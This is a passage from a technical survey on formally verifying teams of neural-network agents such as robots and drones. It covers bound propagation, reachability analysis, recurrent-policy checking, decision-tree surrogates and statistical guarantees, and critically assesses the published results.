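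In their example, two vehicles carry goods to a building site and a third films the work. The shared requirement, which counts for half of the total score, is that the third vehicle and at least one carrier respond quickly to every call. Each vehicle's own task counts for a sixth. A carrier scores only ½ on its own task if it ever travels in bad weather, and 0 if it does not keep returning to base for two steps in a row. When calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. The team can reach this if both carriers travel in bad weather, since (½ + ½ + 1)/6 + 1/2 = 5/6, or if one carrier scores 0 on its own task and the other scores 1.

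An ordinary contract cannot easily express this trade-off. Dewes and Dimitrova's contracts list the permitted ways of dividing each achievable total among the agents, along with each agent's safety assumptions and guarantees. An agent must deliver its share as long as its assumption holds and the others' behaviour makes the share achievable. If the others make that share impossible, the agent only has to do as well as it can on its own task. Dewes and Dimitrova prove that the team reaches the best total if every agent meets its part of the contract, and that every team that reaches the best total satisfies some contract of this kind.

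The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of 30 minutes. The column for a changed agent shows the time needed to check again after revising one agent.

| System | Agents | All agents, one at a time | One changed agent | Whole system at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 | 24 | out of time |
| Shared tasks | 4 | 50 | 4 | 34 |
| Shared tasks, larger | 6 | 156 | 13 | 289 |
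| Helping robots | 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Helping robots, larger | 5 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 | 10 | out of time |

Separate checking was faster in only three of the six systems, but checking one changed agent was always faster than checking the whole system again. That would suit a robot whose owner retrains it often. However, changing a requirement can invalidate the contract, even if the new requirement is easier to meet. For example, if one carrier no longer loses points in bad weather, a better total becomes possible, and a team that still sends the other carrier out no longer achieves the best total.

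In this framework, the agents are finite machines that fully observe each other's outputs. Their programs are given, so the check does not have to search for a strategy.

### When the agents are neural networks

Once training has fixed robot 1's policy, we need to check whether that policy achieves γ. A proof of ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ γ shows only that some winning strategy exists, and the network may not follow the one the model checker found. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) addresses this problem for neural agents with memory, with goals written in temporal logic.

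Checking strategic ability before training is still useful because it can show that a task is achievable with the robot's sensors. If an exact check finds that no memoryless strategy exists, training a network without memory cannot succeed, although a recurrent network might.

The logic is well suited to cases where neural networks control the other agents. A proof of ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ γ covers every choice that robot 2's module allows. If the module describes what robot 2 can physically do, rather than what its current program chooses, the proof holds for any network that might control robot 2, just as a safety proof against AGAR's single-block model does. In the voting scenario, the property likewise holds if a neural network decides whom the coercer punishes.

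Limiting the environment by distance is less helpful for learned agents. Distance depends on which variables an agent reads, and a network with a camera may react to everything in view. If ten robots can all see each other, they are all at distance one, so the bound excludes none of them.

Goals that need some cooperation require a narrower assumption about the other agent. Robot 1 can get across only if robot 2 eventually leaves, but a module that describes robot 2's physical abilities also allows it to stay. STV+AGR cannot supply the missing assumption because it derives assumptions from the transitions in the modules. Robot 2's trained policy may in fact always leave, in which case a proof that fails when robot 2 is free to choose could succeed when it is assumed to follow that policy. But someone has to prove that the network always makes robot 2 leave, in every situation that robot 1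 and the rest of the environment could create. Adding a deadline, such as leaving within 60 seconds, would make the assumption a safety property, so tests could at least refute it.

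## Bounding another agent whose network weights are known

The refinement loop can delete "enter" from a block of states only with a proof that robot 2's network never chooses it there. If the network's weights are available, a program can often prove this by computing bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the block.

### Pushing intervals through a small network

Most of these methods handle networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose robot 2 reads two sensors, x₁ and x₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its network, adapted from an example in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, has two units, and robot 2 enters only if the score s is above 0.3:

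- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- s = y₁ − y₂

The difference x₂ − x₁ can be anything from −1 to 1. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so y₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does y₂. The score is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1. This calculation, known as interval bound propagation, takes little more computation than running the network twice.

The bound of 1 is correct, but it does not rule out "enter". s is never above 0, because it equals −2x₁ when x₂ ≥ x₁ and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. The interval calculation gives a looser bound because it combines y₁ = 1 with y₂ = 0, and no input produces both.

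Linear relaxation loses less information because it bounds each unit by a linear function of the inputs instead of a constant. Between −1 and 1, a ReLU never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so y₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ = x₁ + x₂. Subtracting y₂ from the bound on y₁ gives s ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at most 0.5.

A mixed-integer encoding is exact. It gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and a solver searches over the settings of these variables. With y₁ on, s is −2x₁, and with y₁ off, s is −(x₁ + x₂), so the solver finds the true maximum of 0. A network with k undecided units has up to 2ᵏ settings. Solvers usually skip most of them, but the running time can still grow exponentially with k.

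### Finding the actions that are possible in a block

Splitting the block also tightens the bounds. Halving both sensor ranges divides the block into four squares. Interval propagation excludes "enter" in the two squares where x₁ is at least 0.5, but still allows a score of 0.5 in the other two. Splitting each of those into four brings every remaining bound down to 0.25 or less, which completes the proof with ten squares. Linear relaxation completes it with only the first four.

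For a network that scores several actions, the tool compares them in pairs. It can rule out action a in a block by proving that, for some other action b, b's score minus a's score is positive throughout the block. The remaining set is sound because it includes every action the network can choose there, though it may also include some the network cannot choose.

With such a set for each block, the refinement loop can delete steps while keeping its abstraction of robot 2 sound. If a counterexample depends on an action that the bounds did not exclude, the tool splits that block and recomputes the bounds. Marzari and colleagues note that this takes an exponential number of checks in the worst case.

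### Reachable sets as assumptions

A tool finds where robot 2 could be several steps from now by combining the bounds on the robot's network with a model of how it moves. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used bounding tool, describes the procedure. If π is the policy and f is the movement model, one step takes state x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)). The tool starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains g(x) for every x in that set, and repeats the step from the new set. The resulting sets are an assumption about robot 2 that holds by construction, like the assumptions that AGAR builds.

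For example, suppose robot 2 starts between 5 and 5.5 metres from the crossing, and the bounds show that its network moves it forward by at most half a metre per step and never backward. After t steps it is at least 5 − 0.5t metres away. Robot 1 can therefore assume that the crossing is free of robot 2 for the first nine steps. From the tenth step on, the sets include positions at the crossing, even if the real robot always stops before reaching it.

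Robot 2's network also reacts to robot 1, so the bounds on robot 2's speed depend on where robot 1 might be. The tool can compute both robots' sets together, using the two sets for step t to find the two sets for step t + 1. This applies the circular rule for safety, with its one-step delay, because the bounds on each robot's next position depend only on where both robots could be now.

The computed reachable sets often grow faster than the real range of behaviour. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools bounded the network by itself and passed the result to a separate tool for the dynamics, often with large over-approximation errors. The computation required also grows steeply with the number of state variables, and each additional agent adds more of them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce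 this computation by combining forward sets with backward sets, which start from the states to avoid.

### Working backwards from a collision

Forward reachable sets work poorly for agents trained to avoid each other. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) shows this with an agent that can steer around a stationary agent on either side. A convex set that contains both routes also contains the space between them, where the stationary agent is, so the forward method cannot rule out a collision, even though none occurred in simulation.

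A backward method instead identifies the states from which the policy leads to a collision. Rober, Everett and How developed this for a single neural agent in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022). Their refinements reduced the excess size of the computed sets by up to 88%, and they certified a ground robot in a collision-avoidance test where forward reachability failed.

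With two moving agents, the region to avoid moves too, and another network controls it. If we ask where robot 1 could be one step before a collision, the answer is the whole area, because robot 2 could be anywhere. Dong and colleagues avoid this by working with the position of one agent relative to the other. Their method, ReBAR, has four steps:

1. Describe a collision as a convex region C of relative positions.
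2. Encode both networks and both agents' movements as mixed-integer constraints, and require that the next relative position lies in C.
3. For each of several directions, compute how far the current relative position can extend in that direction. Each answer gives one straight boundary.
4. Take the region P inside all the boundaries. It contains every relative position from which the two networks could cause a collision at the next step.

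If P lies inside C, agents that start apart never collide. Any relative position outside C is then also outside P, so the next relative position is outside C too, and the argument repeats at every step. The proof allows for bounded errors in the agents' position measurements but assumes that the agents stay within the area the analysis covers. P lies inside C for the agent that steers around a stationary one.

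If P extends beyond C, the agents can still use P at run time. At each step they solve a small linear program to check whether their relative position, allowing for measurement error, could lie in P. If not, they will not collide at the next step. Running the method again with P in place of C gives the positions from which a collision could occur in two steps, and so on.

### Results for two and ten agents

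In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples to imitate a hand-written collision-avoidance algorithm. Computing P took 11.2 seconds on average, and each check during operation took 1.4 milliseconds. The networks imitated the algorithm closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001, but P extended beyond C, so the system failed the offline proof and only the check during operation remained. Dong and colleagues also computed the regions for up to five steps before a collision.

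It is unclear how loose P is. The agents collide when their positions differ by at most 1 unit along both axes, and each can move up to 1 unit per step along each axis. If nothing were known about the networks, a collision would be possible in the next step whenever the positions differed by at most 3 units along both axes. These differences form a square with an area of 36, compared with 4 for C. Dong and colleagues report that P is much smaller than this square and contains all the unsafe positions found in two million simulations, but they do not give its area. They say that P includes unsafe cases that sampling missed, but some of the area beyond the sampled positions may be safe, because P is convex and the true unsafe region need not be.

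For more than two agents, ReBAR-MA applies the same analysis to every pair. This covers all collisions, since a collision always involves two agents. While analysing one pair, it treats the other agents' positions as free variables. This coarse environment abstraction makes the result sound wherever the other agents are, without including their networks.

In the tests with 2 to 10 agents, each network had two hidden layers of 20 units. Analyzing each pair took between 202 and 322 seconds, and the time rose only moderately as agents were added. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so analyzing them all takes about five minutes in parallel and up to four hours one after another. These tests measured only running time, because Dong and colleagues had not trained the agents to avoid each other.

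### Temporal properties of agents with memory

ReBAR checks collision properties for networks without memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, covers recurrent networks and any linear temporal logic formula built from linear inequalities about the environment. At each step, an agent's network maps the current observation and memory to an action and a new memory. The environment may have several possible next states, for example because of wind.

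The networks, movements, observations and starting states must all be expressible as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". ReLU networks meet this condition. Hosseini and colleagues use piecewise-linear approximations for movements that involve trigonometric functions, so a proof covers the original system only if the model also allows for the approximation error.

Memory can make interval errors accumulate. Suppose the output unit of the small network also adds its own previous value, so that zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁) with z₀ = 0. The real output is always 0, but interval propagation gives upper bounds of 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three steps, because each step adds the same error again. Interval propagation therefore cannot prove that z₃ ≤ 2.

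Hosseini and colleagues handle such cases with a mixed-integer encoding that has a copy of the variables for every time step. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the solver's search can grow exponentially. To limit the search, the tool first runs the interval calculation and uses the result to fix every ReLU that is certainly on or certainly off. In the example, this removes the on-off variable for y₂.

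A property with a fixed time limit is decidable this way. Without a limit, verification is undecidable in general, so the tool combines partial methods:

- Following all runs for a fixed number of steps can refute "always safe" or prove "eventually reaches the goal".
- An inductive invariant can prove "always safe". The tool collects the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a further step adds nothing new. It also tries starting from all possible states and moving forward until every remaining state is safe.
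- A lasso can refute "eventually reaches the goal". It is a run that returns to an earlier state, memory included, without having reached the goal, so it can repeat forever.

The published pseudocode for the lasso search can report a lasso that doesn't exist, because it reports one whenever the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. Two separate runs can pass through the same state at different times without either of them looping. A sound check has to require that a single run visits the state twice.

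### Benchmark results

In the cart-pole task, a moving cart balances a pole. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved that the pole stays balanced forever under each of four limits on its angle. Each proof took 5 to 12 seconds. A network with one layer of 16 units failed all four checks. With one layer of 32 units, one check took 41 seconds, another took more than two hours, and two ran out of time.

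For a lunar landing network with two recurrent layers of 32 units, Hosseini and colleagues checked the lander's angle after up to ten steps. Checking ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the same encoding without the interval calculation. They describe the improvement as about an order of magnitude, but at ten steps it is a factor of about four. The interval calculation alone settled every case for the first two steps but only one of three at the third.

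The multi-agent test used teams of two and four agents that had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent's network had two recurrent layers of 8 units. The test checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to a landmark. Verification time grew almost exponentially as the number of steps increased to nine.

Hosseini and colleagues report that one of these properties held and the other failed. Their formulas and their description list the two in opposite orders, so it is unclear which one held. The property that held must be that the agent keeps returning, because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies it. Neither property concerns collisions, so the test does not show how the method performs on collision properties.

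### Estimating how often a recurrent policy fails

Sound bounds on a recurrent network's memory usually include values that no real history can produce. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) gives up the guarantee for all cases. For a given situation, such as a position next to an obstacle, it instead estimates what share of the memory values that could occur there lead the network to pick a bad action.

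The RNN-ProVe method records the memories that arise during training and trains a classifier on them to predict which memories are feasible in a given situation. It then samples memories at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and runs the policy on them. By a standard inequality, a margin of 2 percentage points with a 0.05% chance of failure requires about 10,400 accepted samples and the same number of test cases for the classifier.

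On a 4 by 4 navigation grid, RNN-ProVe estimated a violation rate of 1.42%, close to the 1.44% from a slower method that uses an exact list of feasible memories. Sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%, with most of the violations coming from memories that never occur. The slower method took 223 seconds on this grid and more than 45 minutes on a 16 by 16 grid. RNN-ProVe took about 0.03 seconds or less on both, excluding classifier training.

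The stated margins may be too narrow when the classifier makes mistakes. On the 16 by 16 grid, it was wrong in 1.64% of test cases and accepted about 12.7% of the sampled memories. If it had the same error rate on those samples and every error was a wrong acceptance, about 13% of the accepted memories would be infeasible, but the stated margin is only 2.6 percentage points. The test cases also come from training, so they are weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on memories that arise only when robot 2 meets an unfamiliar partner.

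In the multi-agent test, two agents had to push a box together, and each was supposed to choose "push" whenever it stood in front of the box. With networks of 16 and 32 recurrent units, the estimated violation rates were 1.18% and 1.73%, with margins of 1.76 and 2.12 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with true rates anywhere from zero to about 3% and 4%, respectively.

### When separate checks are enough for a team

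Marzari and Marchesini, like Marzari and colleagues in their survey, count a team violation whenever any agent breaks its own requirement, so they can check the agents separately. If every check succeeds, all the individual requirements hold. This proves a team property only if those requirements together imply it.

In the box example, the agents' requirements ensure that the push succeeds once both agents are in position, because it can then fail only if one of them violates its requirement by not pushing. But the requirement applies only to an agent that is already at the box, so two agents that never arrive at the same time satisfy it and never move the box.

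Checking each robot separately can also miss a collision at the crossing, because each robot's decision to enter may be acceptable by itself. Separate checks are enough if robot 1 is required not to enter while robot 2 is inside, and robot 2 is required to satisfy the hand-written assumption from the earlier proofs. The decomposition therefore works once someone has found suitable requirements, but it doesn't help find them.

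The team's score can also understate how often the team fails, because it is the failure rate of the worst agent. If ten agents each fail in 1% of cases, the score is 1%, but by the union bound at least one agent could fail in up to 10% of cases. A score of zero means that no agent fails, so the score can mislead only when some failures remain.

Even the separate checks are not fully independent. Robot 1's memory records what it saw robot 2 do, so the memories it can have depend on how robot 2 behaves. If robot 2's owner retrains it, robot 1 may end up with memories that are new to the classifier, and robot 1's old result may no longer apply even though its own network has not changed.

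### Discharging an assumption or analysing the whole team

To discharge an assumption about robot 2 in an assume-guarantee proof, a tool has to analyse robot 2's network against everything robot 1 might do, without using robot 1's network. Bounding robot 2's output over a whole block meets this requirement if the block includes every sensor reading that robot 1 could cause. The result then holds for any robot 1 policy, but only for robot 2's current weights.

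The framework of Hosseini and colleagues can do the same for temporal properties. The engineer includes only robot 2's network, represents robot 1 by the environment's free choices, and verifies the assumption as a formula. Their multi-agent experiment instead analyzes the joint system, with all the agents' networks in one model, so changing any network invalidates the analysis.

ReBAR also analyses a joint system, although a small one, because each check includes two networks. If one of ten agents gets new weights, 9 of the 45 pairs need a new analysis. Each check could become an assume-guarantee check if robot 2's network were removed from the constraints and robot 2 could choose any movement that its assumption permits. A proof would then cover every policy for robot 2 that satisfies the assumption, but P would be larger, so proof attempts would fail more often.

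RNN-ProVe checks one network at a time, but its result is an estimate over the memory states that arose with particular partners in training. This doesn't discharge an assumption, because the assume-guarantee proof rules require a bound that holds whatever the partners do.

### Current limits of scale

The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes the limits mostly in qualitative terms. Nearly all the tools it lists analyse a single decision, which it describes as the most mature kind of verification. On its single-decision benchmarks, bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers. Verification over many steps has no standard benchmarks, and over-approximation errors grow with the number of steps. The table gives the sizes reached in the experiments described above.

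| Method | Agents | Network of each agent | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAR-MA (Dong and colleagues) | 10, in pairs | 2 hidden layers of 20 units | 1 | 322 s per pair |
| Mixed-integer encoding (Hosseini and colleagues) | 1 | 2 recurrent layers of 32 units | 10 | 396–553 s |
| Mixed-integer encoding (Hosseini and colleagues) | 4 | 2 recurrent layers of 8 units | up to 9 | almost exponential in the number of steps |
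| RNN-ProVe (Marzari and Marchesini) | 2 | 1 recurrent layer of 32 units | 1 | 0.05 s after training the classifier |

The number of steps seriously limits assumptions about progress. An assumption that robot 2 leaves the crossing within 60 seconds covers 60 steps if its network makes one decision per second, and 600 if it makes ten. The longest search Hosseini and colleagues report went to 20 steps, on a task where a single agent swings a pendulum upright. With one recurrent layer of 10 units, each check took about three minutes or less, but with two such layers, three of the four checks exceeded the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

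The type of network matters as well as its size. ReBAR and the framework of Hosseini and colleagues both depend on piecewise-linear networks. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention and softmax operations that are not piecewise linear. Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers as an open problem. They also point out that verification is harder when agents have opposing goals, because it must cover the worst behaviour of a strategic opponent.

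## Replacing a learned policy with a model fitted to its behaviour

The bounding tools need a network's weights, and so far they handle only small networks over a few steps. Where they don't work, a verifier can run the policy many times, fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the recorded behaviour, and check the surrogate instead. Fitting a surrogate requires only queries to the policy, so the method also works for a controller whose weights are hidden. The check on the surrogate can be exact, but the result applies to the real policy only to the extent that the two behave alike.

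### From drone policies to decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, use surrogates to check teams of three to seven simulated drones. The drones have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 by 20 grid. At each step, a drone's recurrent network picks one of five moves and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells. The method has four steps:

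1. Record 100,000 decisions and describe each situation by 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.
2. Fit a decision tree to each drone's decisions. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a leaf, which names a move. With five drones, each tree has about 1,800 leaves.
3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. At each leaf, the modelled drone makes the named move with a probability estimated from separate data, 0.94 on average, and otherwise makes a random different move.
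4. Check the drones two at a time for collisions and add up the results for all pairs, which by the union bound gives an upper limit for the team.

A pair's behaviour also depends on the rest of the team. Farooq and Iqbal replace each remaining drone with a random process estimated from another 1,000 simulated runs. They sort the drone's situation into 48 contexts, based on its region of the grid, its number of neighbours and their distance, and estimate how it moves in each. Four contexts never occurred in these runs, and the others had a median of 87 samples. For contexts with little or no data, they add small artificial counts so that no move has probability zero.

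Earlier work had used decision trees in this way. Farooq and Iqbal cite VIPER, which extracts trees from single agents, and MAVIPER, which extends the idea to several agents. They also cite COOL-MC, which queries the network in reachable states and builds the model from its outputs, so it needs no surrogate and avoids the fitting error. However, they describe it as limited to single agents.

With five drones, the trees chose the same move as the networks in 97.9% of decisions not used for fitting. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2%. Sixteen of the 18 properties met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The table compares the model checker's results for the trees with simulations of the original networks.

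| Property, five drones | Required | Trees | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team makes a coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
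| The team captures all targets in time | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

For seven drones, the sum over the 21 pairs gave a collision probability of 0.41%, and simulation gave 0.38%. The full check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

The kind of message the drones exchange affects how well a tree can imitate their policies. For two other types of policy, whose messages are lists of real numbers, agreement fell to about 85% and verification took three to four times as long.

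### How much 97.9% agreement proves

If disagreements are independent across steps, a drone's tree and network agree throughout a 200-step run with probability 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%. They disagree an average of 4.2 times per run.

Most of these disagreements are probably harmless, since Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of them occurred within two cells of another drone. But under the same independence assumption, each drone still has a disagreement that close to another drone in about a quarter of runs. This is far higher than the estimated collision probability of 0.3%, so the agreement rate alone cannot support the estimate.

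Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound. Suppose that the tree and the network start in the same situation and face the same random events. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so a collision can occur in one and not the other only after a disagreement. If they disagree at a rate of ε per step over H steps, then

P(collision with the network) ≤ P(collision with the tree) + Hε.

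With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the last term is 4.2. The bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge, because a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the total below 1%, the tree and network would have to agree on at least 99.9965% of decisions. This figure accounts for disagreements by only one drone. With five drones, the maximum disagreement rate for each would be about a fifth as high.

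### Estimated neighbours and the error budget

The model of the remaining drones is a separate source of error. The fitted process has only one average behaviour for each context, so it is not an over-approximation. If a drone turns left after one message and right after another, the model turns left or right at random. Real drones might therefore collide more often than modelled ones. Farooq and Iqbal say that they do not claim provably conservative bounds.

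They estimate how large this error could be. Halving the number of calibration runs changed the result by 0.08 percentage points. They treat this as the largest possible error for each pair and multiply it by 21 pairs to get 1.68 points. Adding this to 0.41% gives 2.09%, which is above the 1% threshold, although they state that the total stays well below it.

The multiplication may be a mistake, because Farooq and Iqbal first report the 0.08 points as a change in the whole team's collision probability. If that is right, the total is 0.49%, which meets the threshold. In either case, the error could be larger than 0.08 points, because comparing 500 runs with 1,000 shows only how much the estimate varies with the amount of data. The comparison cannot reveal an error that both estimates share, such as one caused by using only 48 contexts.

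To address these gaps, Farooq and Iqbal simulate the original networks, without trees or estimated neighbours. Over 10,000 episodes, the networks' safety results differed from those of the trees by at most 0.6 percentage points. The trees did slightly worse than the networks in all six rows of the table, which is the safe direction for an error, but the method does not guarantee this.

This is good evidence that five drones collide in fewer than 1% of runs from random starting positions, but the simulation supports that claim without the trees. A model checker would add more in situations that nobody has simulated. Farooq and Iqbal suggest rechecking the same trees for other starting positions, such as drones that start close together, but their evidence that the trees match the networks comes from random starting positions. Of the disagreements they found between the trees and the networks,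 68% occurred where a drone had at least three others within range, so the trees may be less accurate when the drones start close together.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A fitted model can allow for error by giving a range for each probability. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) studies models in which every transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. At each step, an imaginary opponent called nature picks any probabilities within the bounds, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A result that holds against every choice by nature therefore holds for any policy whose probabilities always stay within the bounds, even if the policy has memory.

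For example, suppose testers run a sealed robot 2 through 6,000 independent encounters in which robot 1 is inside the crossing. Robot 2 waits in 95% of them, creeps forward in 4% and enters in 1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, all three true rates are within 0.02 of these figures with 95% confidence. Suppose also that creeping forward leads to a collision with probability 0.1 and entering always leads to one.

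| Robot 2's action | Observed rate | Interval | Probability of a collision afterwards | Nature's worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Creeps forward | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Enters | 0.01 | 0 to 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

To find the worst choice, the tool gives each action its lower bound, which uses 0.95 of the probability. It then gives as much of the remaining 0.05 as possible to the most dangerous action, entering, which takes 0.03. Creeping forward takes the other 0.02. The probability of a collision is then 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.034, compared with 0.014 for the observed rates. For longer runs, the tool repeats this calculation in every state until the values settle. Bahmani and colleagues applied such methods to models with up to 7,200 states and to others with nearly 15 million transitions.

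These intervals allow for sampling error but not for differences between the situations that a context groups together. Suppose again that robot 2 wrongly enters with probability 0.01 in dry weather and 0.03 in rain, and that half of the tests took place in rain. The average is 0.02, and with enough tests the interval around it narrows until it excludes both 0.01 and 0.03. A sound interval must contain the probability for every state and history in the context, and more tests in mixed weather cannot ensure that.

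Farooq and Iqbal propose intervals of this kind for the neighbouring drones, so the same problem would arise. Their expected widths also look too small. They plan to use 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions, and expect widths of 0.03 to 0.05, which would raise the five-drone collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%. With 87 samples, however, such an interval is at least 0.059 wide, and more than 0.25 wide for a move that occurs about half the time. For 99% confidence in all five moves and 48 contexts at once, the intervals must be at least about 0.12 wide. The real bound could therefore exceed the 1% threshold.

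Intervals that start at zero can make liveness impossible to prove. If robot 2 leaves the crossing with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 at each step, it eventually leaves with probability 1, wherever in that interval each step's probability falls. If the interval runs from 0 to 0.3, the probability could be 0 at every step, and robot 2 would never leave.

Bahmani and colleagues call a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a probability with a lower bound above zero, and show that stable models are much easier to check. They argue that models learned from data are naturally stable because every observed transition has a positive probability. But this argument treats transitions that never occurred in the data as impossible. If robot 2 never enters wrongly in 87 tests, the true rate could still be several percent.

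### Proving that the model is close to the policy

When the policy's weights are available, proofs can replace the sampled agreement rate. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a block of states. If each leaf allows every action that a bounding tool cannot rule out in its block, the tree over-approximates the policy's behaviour. For a policy that chooses actions at random, proved bounds on each action's probability can serve as the model's probability intervals. Unlike intervals estimated from samples, these bounds hold for every state in the block.

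This would be difficult for the drones, because their networks are recurrent and use attention.

*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (2025) handles a related case in which a machine-learning model supplies the transition probabilities. The method includes that model in an optimisation problem and computes exact results without fitting a surrogate. It works well for small neural networks but becomes slower as they get deeper or wider.

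### Learned models with statistical guarantees

In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) train the policy and its simplified model together. Their agent crosses a large area room by room while avoiding moving adversaries, with a known map of the rooms but unknown dynamics inside them. Training produces policies for leaving a room in each direction, along with latent models, which are finite Markov decision processes over simplified states. The policy sees only the simplified state, so it follows the same rules in the latent model as in the real room.

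A planner then decides which exit to aim for in each room. It uses a small model that represents each room policy by a single number, its estimated value for reaching the chosen exit safely. This value is discounted, so success after i steps counts as γⁱ, where γ is slightly below 1.

The guarantee depends on the transition loss L. For each state, Delgrange and colleagues compare the probabilities of the next simplified state in the real environment and in the latent model. The difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. L is its average over the states that the policy visits in the long run. They then prove that

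average difference between real and predicted value ≤ γL/(1 − γ).

The factor γ/(1 − γ) equals the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … and appears because the model can be wrong again at every later step. It plays the same role as the number of steps H in the bound for decision trees.

Since the real probabilities are unknown, the method estimates L from recorded transitions. It averages the probabilities that the latent model assigned to the observed next states and subtracts the result from 1. With about 15,000 transitions, L is less than the estimate plus 0.01 with 95% confidence. This kind of guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC).

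In the experiments, the estimated losses ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in the video game Doom. With γ = 0.99, even a loss of 0.32 gives a bound of about 32 on the average difference between two values, which is useless because both values lie between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 would require a loss of about 0.001. The bound for the agent's starting states is weaker still, because it also grows with the average length of an episode.

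The method's loss estimate is part of the problem because it stays high whenever the adversaries are unpredictable, even if the model is perfect. Suppose an adversary turns left or right with equal probability and the latent model predicts exactly this. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The predictions were sometimes accurate. In Doom with eight adversaries, the latent model predicted a value of 0.242, and simulation gave 0.234. But in one grid world with nine rooms, it predicted 0.434, and simulation gave 0.010. Delgrange and colleagues regard the grid-world predictions as consistent with the simulations. The 0.434 prediction lies between the simulated value and the undiscounted success rate of 70%, but that range is very wide.

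Even a small loss would give a guarantee only under several conditions:

- The environment resets after each episode.
- The simplified states preserve which real states are goals and which are unsafe.
- The samples come from the long-run behaviour of the policy being checked.
- Training in each room covers the states that the agent will visit when it follows the planner.

The adversaries' behaviour is also part of each room's dynamics, so changing their policies requires a new estimate of the loss. Delgrange and colleagues reused their Doom models with 20 adversaries instead of eight. The model predicted 0.087 and simulation gave 0.069, but a loss estimated with eight adversaries cannot guarantee that the models stay accurate with 20.

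### Models of a neural network's perception

An agent's own camera can also be too complex to model exactly. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) treats the camera and the network that interprets its images as part of the control program's environment, and builds an abstract model of that environment.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ values, so Hsieh's model leaves out the images and maps the vehicle's true position and heading to a set of estimates that the network might produce. For each small region of positions and headings, Hsieh fits a linear prediction of the network's estimate. An optimisation program then finds the smallest deviation from this prediction that could make the controller break its safety invariant, and the set contains all estimates with a smaller deviation. The model is therefore safe by construction,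 and tests measure how often the real network's estimates fall within the set. As with the weakest assumption, the requirement on the network comes from the safety proof.

When Hsieh used the finest division, the lane-tracking vehicle's network stayed within the set in more than 90% of tests for several regions. That still allows frequent failures. If 10% of the estimates fall outside the set and the camera takes ten images a second, the proof's assumption fails about once a second. A failure may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer rules one out. Hsieh describes testing the assumption, rather than proving it, as a compromise made because a rigorous proof is often intractable.

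*Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to drones that fly in formation. Each drone estimates its position relative to the drone ahead by comparing images from their two cameras. The errors grow with distance, so the contract for the vision system limits the relative error. It requires the estimated and true distances to round to the same power of a number a. With a = 1.21, this allows errors of about 10%. The contract also limits errors in direction.

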